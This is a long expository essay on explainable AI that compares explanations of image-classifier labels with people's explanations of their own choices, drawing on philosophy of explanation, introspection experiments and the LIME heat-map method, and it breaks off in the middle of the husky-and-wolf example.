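# Explaining a Classification: Whether Machine-Learning Models Should Meet a Higher Standard than People

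## What an explanation of a photograph's label could be

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog", "wolf" or "cat". Most good classifiers today are neural networks. They learn from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and the people who build them often cannot say why a particular photograph got a particular label. A field of research called explainable AI tries to explain such results. Engineers want these explanations so they can find faults, and people who have lost a loan or a job because of a model's output want them so they can contest it. Philosophers also ask two older questions: what counts as an explanation, and whether it is fair to demand more of one from a machine than from a person doing the same job.

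A classifier labels a photograph of a grey animal with drooping ears and a collar, standing on grass, as "dog". A person also calls it a dog. If asked why, the person will probably shrug and say a few words about the ears, and the questioner will accept that. Whether the model's label needs a better explanation than the person's depends on what would explain the label in each case, because nobody can say which of two explanations is better without some idea of what explanations are for.

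### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. In the standard picture, which the philosopher Will Fleisher gives in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. The first layer takes in the pixel values, the last has one unit for each label, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights by running a great many labelled photographs through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong.

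The hidden layers turn pixels into features, which are measurements of something in the picture. Early layers tend to measure edges and patches of colour. Later layers may measure something with an ordinary name, like fur or an ear, though nothing guarantees it. The last layer weighs the features and produces one score per label. The example below, for the photograph of the grey animal, is invented and far tidier than any real network.

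| Feature | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "wolf" | Adds to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and four legs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drooping ears | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Collar | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Grey coat | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Scores can be any size, so one more step converts them into probabilities. The usual rule, the softmax function, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

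- dog: e^4.0 = 54.6, and 54.6 / 67.8 is about 81%
- wolf: e^2.5 = 12.2, and 12.2 / 67.8 is about 18%
- cat: e^0 = 1, and 1 / 67.8 is about 1%

The model outputs the label with the highest probability, which is "dog".

The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 2.0 to every score doesn't change them. The top row of the table, fur and four legs, therefore has no effect on the outcome, even though it supplies half of the dog score. The odds of dog against wolf depend only on the gap of 1.5 between their scores, which makes them about 4.5 to 1 (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5).

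The percentages have to add up to 100% across the model's labels, so a photograph of a teapot would come out as some mixture of dog, wolf and cat. The 81% is an output of the calculation, and somebody has to measure separately whether the model is right about 81 times in 100 when it gives that figure. With more labels, the probabilities tend to be lower. Fleisher reproduces a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "Labrador" a probability of just 0.21.

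Developers of real networks don't have a table like this one. They know how each unit works, how the units connect and what every weight is, but as Fleisher describes it, they often do not know what each unit or layer contributes to tracking anything in the world. Some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. This condition, in which the internal grounds of an output are unknown, is called opacity. Trade secrecy and a reader's lack of technical training can also cause it, and those causes have obvious remedies, but opacity to the experts themselves has no obvious remedy. The person looking at the photograph shares this condition, since nobody can read off the weights in their own visual system.

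### Several things people mean by "why"

A pedigree certificate from the animal's owner would show that "dog" is the right label, but not how the model or the person arrived at it. The certificate is a justification. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification shows why a decision is good, whether or not it describes the process that led to the decision. An explanation, in the sense that matters here, is an account of why this output came about. An accurate explanation can also be a weak justification. "The collar tipped the balance" may be an accurate explanation of the label, but it does little to justify it, because a tame wolf can wear a collar.

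Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour a decision, and motivating reasons, which actually moved the person who made it. The animal's descent from a long line of spaniels is a normative reason to call it a dog. If the person called it a dog because of its collar, the collar was the motivating reason. Talk of motivation fits a classifier badly, but the considerations that favour its label can likewise differ from the part of the calculation that produced it.

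A difference between the reason given for a label and the process that produced it is harmless for a photograph of a pet, but not when the decision is about a person. Fleisher gives the example of a bank that turns down a loan applicant and cites low income. Low income may well be a good reason to refuse a loan, but if the refusal actually came from something else, the bank has failed to give the applicant the explanation it owes. In such a case, the justification must also accurately describe how the decision was made.

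The distinction that causes the most trouble in practice is between faithfulness, which is how far an explanation describes what really produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it sounds. "It has drooping ears" is both plausible and faithful for the network in the table. If the weights were changed so that the ears contributed nothing to any label, the explanation would no longer be faithful, but it would sound just as convincing. A listener couldn't tell the difference from the sentence alone, and an explainer may have little incentive to point it out. Miller notes that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces may serve the explainer better than the true cause, even though the user wanted to understand the decision.

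A single event also has explanations at several levels. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that people take towards things, which Miller lists as the physical, the design and the intentional. At the physical level, the word "dog" appeared because currents in a chip switched certain transistors on and off. At the design level, it appeared because training made units that respond to drooping ears feed into the dog score. At the intentional level, people explain by beliefs and aims, as when someone says "dog" because she noticed the collar, took the animal for a pet and wanted to give a true answer. All of these explanations can be correct at once. People mostly give intentional explanations for human decisions and mostly demand design-level ones for a machine's, and some philosophers have used this mismatch to argue for equal standards.

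Dennett also pointed out, in a passage that Miller summarises, that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them that way. A person who asks why a model labelled a photograph "dog" may want to know how it calculated the label, or why anyone built a model to identify dogs.

### Laws, and a flagpole

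Much of the modern philosophy of explanation descends from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. It then climbs, because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Both the drop and the rise can be deduced from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

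Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for explaining an event. The event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs. The premises must also be testable, at least in principle, and true. Hempel and Oppenheim added that explanation and prediction have the same form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event.

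The classifier does superbly by these rules. Take the pixel values as the conditions and the weights and the arithmetic as the laws, and "dog" follows with certainty. The same premises would have predicted it. (A purist could object that facts about one network are hardly laws of nature. The purist can have the laws of electronics instead, and a much longer deduction.)

By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, a person explains a photograph's label very badly. "It has drooping ears" does not entail the label, because nobody knows a law connecting drooping ears to the word a person says. Hempel and Oppenheim made the same complaint about explaining a car crash by a burst tyre, because too many premises are missing for anyone to have predicted the crash from it. They would not have been satisfied with "it looks like my neighbour's spaniel" either, since they held that pointing out a resemblance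 explains something only if it refers, at least tacitly, to general laws.

So on what philosophers call the covering-law account, the machine is more transparent than the person. Hardly anyone who has asked a neural network's developers for an explanation would agree. Two famous counterexamples, both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, help to show where the account goes wrong.

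The first is a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this seems to explain the shadow well. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, the angle and the same laws. This deduction meets the same conditions, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is as tall as it is. The table of scores can be reversed in the same way. One can deduce that the collar contributed 1.0 by subtracting the other three rows from the dog score of 4.0, but the score does not explain the collar's contribution.

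The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones does not get pregnant. The deduction is valid and the premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. Likewise, the model labels every copy of this photograph named "rex.jpg" as "dog", but the file name doesn't affect the label. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. A full printout of a network's weights has the same problem as the Jones example on a much larger scale, because it includes everything that affected the label and a huge amount that didn't, without marking which is which.

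Hempel later extended the account to explanations that only make an event highly probable, which would include a remark such as "this model gives the label 'dog' to 97% of animals with drooping ears". Miller's review of the psychology suggests that people find such remarks unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. The listener already knew that the model tends to do this sort of thing and was asking what makes it do so.

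### What if the collar were gone?

If explanations cite causes, we need a definition of a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents the philosopher James Woodward's definition, which is based on experiments. One thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, solely by changing the first. On this account, a good explanation shows both that the event was to be expected and how it would have differed if the conditions had been different.

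This deals with both counterexamples, because shortening the shadow with a lamp does not change the flagpole's height, and taking John Jones off the pill does not make him pregnant. The method is also practical for a classifier, since anyone with access to the model can edit the photograph and run the model again.

In the invented network, painting out the collar lowers the dog score by 1.0 and raises the wolf score by 0.5, so both end up at 3.0 and the labels tie at 49% each. Removing the drooping ears instead makes "wolf" win with 55%. Each of these results supports a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Woodward would accept "without those ears it would have come out as a wolf". He would reject the file name, because renaming the file changes nothing. If the question is which label wins, he would also reject the fur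 and four legs, because removing them lowers every score by the same amount.

Explaining a label by intervention has two problems. First, painting out a collar leaves a smudge, and a network may respond to the smudge, so the change in output is weaker evidence about the collar than it seems. Second, the relationship an intervention reveals may hold only within a limited range. The encyclopedia's example is a spring, whose force grows in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. Similarly, "collars favour dog" might hold in a real network for this photograph and very similar ones but fail for a cat on a lead. An explanation by intervention should therefore give some idea of which images it applies to.

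Testing with edited versions of a photograph works much less well on people than on models, because people remember the original by the time they see the second version. A model with fixed weights can process a thousand versions without being influenced by the earlier ones.

### Why "dog" rather than "wolf"?

Interventions reveal what an outcome depends on, and it usually depends on a great many things. Which of them belong in the answer? Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argued in 1980 that this depends on the question. On van Fraassen's analysis a why-question has a topic, a contrast class (the alternatives that the questioner has in mind) and a relevance relation (the kind of answer that would count). "Why is the label 'dog'?" could mean any of these:

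- why "dog" rather than "wolf"
- why this photograph came out as "dog" when the next one, of the same animal, came out as "wolf"
- why the model outputs "dog" today when last month's version output "wolf"

The answers will have little in common. The useful answer to the last question concerns what the developers changed, and the animal's ears are irrelevant.

The relevance relation has proved to be the weak point of van Fraassen's theory. He told a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and concluded that a shadow can explain a height in the right context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that the builder's wish for the shadow explained the height, and that the wish came before the tower. They also objected that the theory doesn't limit what can count as relevant. An astrologer could pick "astral influence" as the relation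 and explain the time of a person's death by the position of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this out, but then current science, rather than his theory, mostly determines what counts as relevant. The objection applies with some force to commercial classifiers, where the company that supplies the explanation may also decide what is relevant.

Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, kept the contrast and tied it to causes. *Making a Difference* argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. A drought, for example, explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than another country that had the same drought. India's lack of food reserves may explain that. Both are causes of the famine,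 and which one made the difference depends on the contrast.

Subtracting one column of the table from another shows how much each feature favours one label over the other. For dog against wolf, the ears count 2.0 in favour and the collar 1.5 in favour, while the coat counts 2.0 against, leaving a gap of 1.5. For dog against cat, the ears count 3.0 in favour and the collar 1.0, and the coat makes no difference. The collar therefore decides between dog and wolf but matters little between dog and cat. If someone asks why the label is "dog", the answer "fur and four legs" is true of the dog score but explains neither contrast.

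Lipton left some difficulties open, including what to do when several differences pull in opposite directions, as the ears and the coat do here. Another arises when the alternative never happened, so there is no second case to compare. Both are unusually easy to handle for classifiers, at least in principle, because a classifier computes a score for every label from the same photograph, including the labels that lost. No one can look up a comparable score for "wolf" when a person says "dog".

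Lipton also has the best argument against giving people the complete deduction. If a car is belching black smoke, a full covering-law explanation of the smoke may not help the driver. Many of the causes of the smoke also make the engine run, and removing one of those will stop the car. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. An engineer with a misclassified photograph and a full list of the model's weights is in much the same position, and needs to know why the model produced the wrong label rather than the right one.

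### Opening the thing up

Biologists tend to want a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, their arrangement and the steps they go through. To explain how a nerve cell fires, for example, they describe the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a randomised trial, which can establish that a drug brings about recovery without revealing how the drug works.

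By this standard, painting out the collar is like a drug trial, because it shows that the collar matters but not how. A mechanist would also want to know which units respond to the collar, where their signals go, and at what point the evidence against "wolf" enters the calculation. The mechanist would find the person's answer hopeless, since the relevant parts of a person are areas of the visual brain, which nobody can report on by looking inward.

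Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The philosopher Carl Craver holds that even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes the channels. Critics answer that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse. The critics have the stronger case for neural networks, where every weight is available but there is little assurance that the units divide into parts with identifiable jobs. Fleisher reports that in many cases the more accurate networks are harder to break down into such parts. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have had to propose their own criteria for when they have found a mechanism.

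### Explaining it to somebody

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other and drew out four findings that, in Miller's view, most AI researchers did not know. Everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they address why one thing happened rather than another. They are selective, since people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes out of many, with predictable biases. They are social, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe. Finally, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

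Miller illustrates this with an imaginary arthropod classifier that gives short answers, each depending on what the user has just asked. When a user asks why it labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It does not mention eyes, wings or stingers, although it measures those too. The user then asks how it arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs on the image. Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

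On this view, "it has drooping ears and a collar, and wolves don't" is close to an ideal explanation. The table of scores is raw material for an explanation. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it is causal attribution, and that the viewer may still have to work out the explanation alone.

All of this is evidence about what satisfies people, and a fluent, made-up explanation can satisfy them just as well. Selectivity spares the listener a million irrelevant weights, but it also lets the explainer choose the most flattering cause.

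Fleisher holds that an explanation succeeds when it gives somebody understanding, a standard that takes account of the audience without giving up on truth. A person understands why something happened if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it. To grasp the information, they must accept it and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding comes in degrees, and a person can have it even when some of the information is false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no room and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but students still learn from the law why a gas behaves as it does.

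Fleisher uses this to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. Many methods in explainable AI build a second, simpler model that imitates the classifier, and use it to explain the classifier. Critics have called the result "fool's gold". In Fleisher's reconstruction, they argue that the simpler model computes something different from the original, that it matches the original's outputs imperfectly, and that an explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises, since a simple model that matched perfectly would make the original unnecessary, but rejects the third. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which bats reproduce asexually and the population is infinite. These assumptions are wildly false, but biologists make them deliberately, to remove complications and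 make one pattern clear, which is that returning favours benefits bats in the long run.

This answers the claim that such methods can never explain anything. If a difference in inner workings were enough to disqualify an explanation, most of science would be disqualified too. But the comparison makes the methods look better than they are. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down because they tested it on gases. Somebody has to find where a simplified account of a classifier breaks down, and the work starts again for each new model. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same label, and that some are easy to fool. Simplification can also justify leaving out a feature that made little difference, but not naming the ears if they had no effect on the label.

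### Four tests

These accounts disagree on many points, but together they provide four tests for any explanation of a label, whether a person or a model produced the label.

To be faithful, an explanation has to describe what actually produced the output. It may simplify, as the gas law does, but it may not make anything up.

An explanation could give the reason a photograph received one label rather than another. "It has fur" does not explain this, even when it is true and fur contributed more to the score than anything else.

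We can also ask whether an explanation can be checked. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted its premises to be open to test, and Woodward's interventions are one way to test them. Being checkable is different from being faithful, because an explanation might be perfectly faithful even though nobody outside the company, or nobody but the person giving it, could confirm that.

Whether an explanation of a photograph's label is useful depends on its audience. An engineer looking for a fault, a pet owner who is merely curious, and a court each need something different.

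An explanation can pass all four tests even if the label is wrong, such as when a model labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog.

Few explanations will be faithful, checkable, contrastive and easy to follow all at once. The full printout of a model's weights is as faithful as anything could be, and anyone with the model can check it by running the numbers, but it singles out no contrast and almost nobody can use it. A neat sentence about ears and collars names a contrast and anyone can follow it, but listeners can't tell whether it is made up. This is true whether the sentence comes from a model or a person. A person may sincerely believe she chose the label because of the ears, but her sincerity is no evidence that she did.

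## People asked to explain their own choices

To test whether people explain their choices faithfully, a psychologist has to know what influenced a choice without relying on the chooser's account. One way is to introduce a known influence and then ask people what affected their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments of this kind, added several of their own, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

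### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their most famous experiment, they posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical. The experimenters had tried and failed to sway people with the smell of the stockings, but found by accident that people chose the pair at the right-hand end of the row almost four times as often as the pair at the left-hand end.

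Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone said no, and many looked worried about the interviewer.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation judge what would plausibly make somebody choose a pair of stockings, rather than consulting any record of what went on in their heads. The knit, sheerness and weave seem like good reasons to choose a pair, but its place on a table doesn't. Similarly, someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may just have asked herself why people enjoy parties and checked that her worst enemies weren't there. Her answer may well be right, since theories about why people enjoy parties are often right.

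An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, shows people preferring a plausible cause to the real one. Maier's subjects had to grab two hanging cords at once, and the solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When they were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most of them then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later said the hint had helped. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

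If people explain their choices by applying general theories, an outsider with the same theories should explain those choices just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be crisis counsellor. The women got different versions, in some of which the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much such details would influence their own ratings.

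Comparing the versions showed the real effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports tracked these effects perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For how much the readers liked her, how sympathetic they thought she would be and how flexible, the correlations for their reports were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of introspection (looking inward at one's own mental processes) unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be.

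### The wrong photograph

The stocking experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. Position affected choices across the group, but one shopper may really have thought the weave of the last pair looked finer. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that individuals were wrong.

An experimenter showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected.

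The experimenters excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Switches were no easier to spot when the two faces looked very different. When the experimenters asked the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if somebody switched the photographs in an experiment like this one.

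Most of these people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Other explanations clearly described the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many fitted either face. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between those that did and those that didn't.

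The experiment shows that confidence and detail are no guide to whether an explanation is faithful, since the false explanations had just as much of both. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of the result, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be argued for. The data don't require that reading, because the raters would still have found no difference even if every explanation of an unswitched choice were true.

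The participants weren't being especially foolish, either. They had every reason to think that the photograph in front of them was the one they had picked, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them. Asked why they had chosen this face, they looked at it and found something to like. (In follow-up studies, some people even stuck to the reasons they had given this way.)

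### Asking about what nobody noticed

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people for information they never had. On their account, people can report what they were paying attention to, because it passes through short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and have to infer an answer. A shopper who gave no thought to the order of the stockings can't remember the order influencing her.

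They also objected to how the experimenters asked their questions. Many of the studies compared groups who had received different treatment, and a person in one group can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another. Some studies asked people how they would have reacted if things had been different, which they couldn't answer from memory. In others, the experimenters waited long enough before asking that it was easier to make up a sensible answer than to recall a true one.

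Under better conditions, people's words and actions agree closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people's reasons for placing a card fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The first result is better evidence, because people who invent a reason after placing a card will presumably invent one that fits.

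In *Degraded conditions* (2014), the philosopher Louise Antony makes a simpler objection to the stockings experiment. The four pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave for thinking one better had to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing colour vision in dim light. Introspection might work well when people have reasons for their choices, and fail only when they have none.

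Antony also discusses a suggestion by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, that the shoppers may have worked from left to right and followed a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, take the next". A shopper following this rule would end up at the right-hand end without caring about position, so she would be more or less correct to deny that position had influenced her. But this doesn't make the shoppers' explanations correct, because they talked about quality and, as Antony admits, didn't report the rule.

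*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics misread the stocking case in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or thinking back on it afterwards. If this is right, a shopper could be perfectly aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one, and the experiment would provide no evidence of how good that awareness was.

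That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it is not much help to somebody who wants an explanation. People who ask "why did you choose that pair?" want to know the cause, and they nearly always ask after the choice. If introspection doesn't reveal causes, the answer has to come from reasoning or memory, which is what the stocking study tested.

### A hundred choices between two homes

Antony saw that the ideal experiment would be hard to design, because the person would need a real reason for choosing and the experimenter would need to know that reason. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) come close in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They worked out each person's reasons from a long series of choices, instead of planting an influence.

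In two of the five studies, people chose between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask about it later. A third study used real films instead of homes, and people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

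The textbook way to make such a choice is to give each attribute a weight, multiply each weight by the home's score on that attribute, and add up the results. People may also take shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, counting every attribute they care about equally, or noting only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these can be combined, which gives six possible methods in all.

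In an invented example with two attributes, home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, except where a shortcut replaces these weights.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.620 | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555 | A |
| Go by size alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
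| Count both attributes equally | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | B |
| Note only which home is better on each | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Someone who picks home A could be using any of three methods. A hundred choices between different pairs of homes reveal much more than one choice does, because each combination of weights and method predicts a different pattern. A computer program finds the combination that best fits the person's choices. Morris and colleagues checked the program on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they already knew, and it recovered both. Only 40% of the real people used the textbook method. Research in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so it probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

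After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. Morris and colleagues scored each person by the correlation between the nine weights they reported and the nine the program found. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

These averages slightly overstate how well people did, because about half of those choosing homes went by a single attribute and only had to name it to get a perfect score. Without them, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, which is still good. People were worse at identifying the method they used to choose. Between 35% and 47% got it right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

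In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues essentially applied Nisbett and Wilson's rule about outsiders. They showed each of several hundred observers all of one original participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The original participants had no such bonus, but their correlations were still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This was a harder test than the job application one, because those outsiders hadn't seen anyone's choices.

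Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues couldn't find out why. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else. So a listener can't use a good average to decide whether to believe a particular person.

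People could have beaten the observers without introspecting, because they might have known something about themselves that the observers didn't, such as how much they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. To test it, they suggest changing people's choices with something people wouldn't expect to matter, like a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether people can report the change. That test would be similar to the stocking experiment, and it isn't clear that people would pass.

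### Back to the drooping ears

None of these experiments asked people why they had called an animal a dog, so applying the results to photographs takes some inference. The choices between homes seem a poor guide, because people read the attributes in a table and had at least seven seconds to think about them. Morris and colleagues suspect that people would be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. A photograph of a dog comes with no list of attributes, and most people recognise the dog before they have thought about its ears.

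Both sides of the old dispute over people's reports of their own thinking agree that people usually can't report how they recognise things. Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people are almost entirely unaware of how they perceive things, and thought it absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on converging parallel lines to judge a distance. Ericsson and Simon, who defended people's reports in general, held that the intermediate steps of immediate recognition don't usually enter short-term memory, so people can't report them. They added that practice makes a process more automatic and harder to report, and most adults have had a lot of practice at recognising dogs.

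Ericsson and Simon describe a case that resembles the photograph more closely than stockings or homes do. In an experiment with a wheel of fortune, visual patterns signalled whether the player was about to win. One boy learned to anticipate the wins correctly, but when the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. He gave a description only because they pressed him, and it contradicted the actual signals, so he was a good classifier with a false explanation. This is an anecdote about one child, but both accounts would predict it.

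In a 1932 study, people learned to sort examples of a concept correctly and then tried to define it. Between 20% and 25% of the successful learners' definitions were defective, usually because they were too broad. The explanation "It has drooping ears" is also too broad, since many goats have them too.

So a person who says "drooping ears" may be giving evidence for the label rather than the cause of her choice. She already knows the animal is a dog, and when she looks at the photograph again to explain why, the ears are an obvious thing to mention, much as the people holding the wrong photograph found something to like in it. Her answer is a good justification and might also be the true explanation, but a listener can only check that the ears droop. An experimenter could show some people the original photograph and others a version with the ears edited, but this would only measure the average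 effect of the ears, and she might be an exception.

Her explanation deserves more trust if she had to work the answer out. Suppose the animal might be a husky or a wolf, and she checks its ears, tail and eyes against a field guide before deciding. She attends to each feature in turn, so by Ericsson and Simon's account she should be able to report them. The results for homes also give some reason to believe her about which features counted most.

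How well people can explain a choice therefore depends a lot on the kind of decision, and so does the standard a model would have to beat. That standard is very low for recognizing a dog instantly. It may be higher for a loan, because a loan officer reading an applicant's income and debts off a form is doing something quite like choosing between homes in a table. But Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated to stay ignorant of their own social biases, or may not want to admit to them. The loan officer could be fairly accurate about how much the applicant's income counted and still be badly wrong about how much the surname did.

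## A wolf recognised by the snow: explanation by heat map

People can't reliably report what made them see a dog in a photograph, but a classifier's developers can test it directly. They can cover part of the photograph, run the model again and see how the label changes. They usually present the results as a heat map, a copy of the photograph in which bright colours mark the parts that most affected the label. Heat maps are a kind of feature attribution, a term for any method that scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output.

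### Hiding the ears

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that works on any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies, and greys out a random selection of patches in each. It records the classifier's probability for the label on every copy. Then it fits a much simpler model to the results, and the explanation is the fixed amount that each visible patch adds to the probability in that model.

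To find them, LIME makes this sum, taken over all the copies, as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a copy, z′ lists the patches still visible in it, f(z) is the classifier's probability and g(z′) is the simple model's estimate. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that closely resemble the original photograph, so the simple model has to be most accurate on those copies. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero amount, because people could not take in hundreds.

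The invented network gave the grey animal an 81% chance of being a dog. If greying out the ears or the collar cleanly removes that feature, and the four possible copies of the image count equally, the best simple model starts at 8% and adds 43 percentage points when the ears are visible and 27 when the collar is visible.

| Copy | Network's probability of "dog" | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
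| Ears and collar visible | 81% | 78% |
| Collar hidden | 49% | 51% |
| Ears hidden | 33% | 35% |
| Both hidden | 11% | 8% |

The heat map would colour the ears more strongly than the collar. The estimates are slightly off because the network doesn't add up probabilities, and for some networks the misfit will be much worse. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure and report this misfit. They also admit that patches can't express some explanations. For example, no patch is responsible when a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

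### Twenty photographs of wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such maps help people spot one. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

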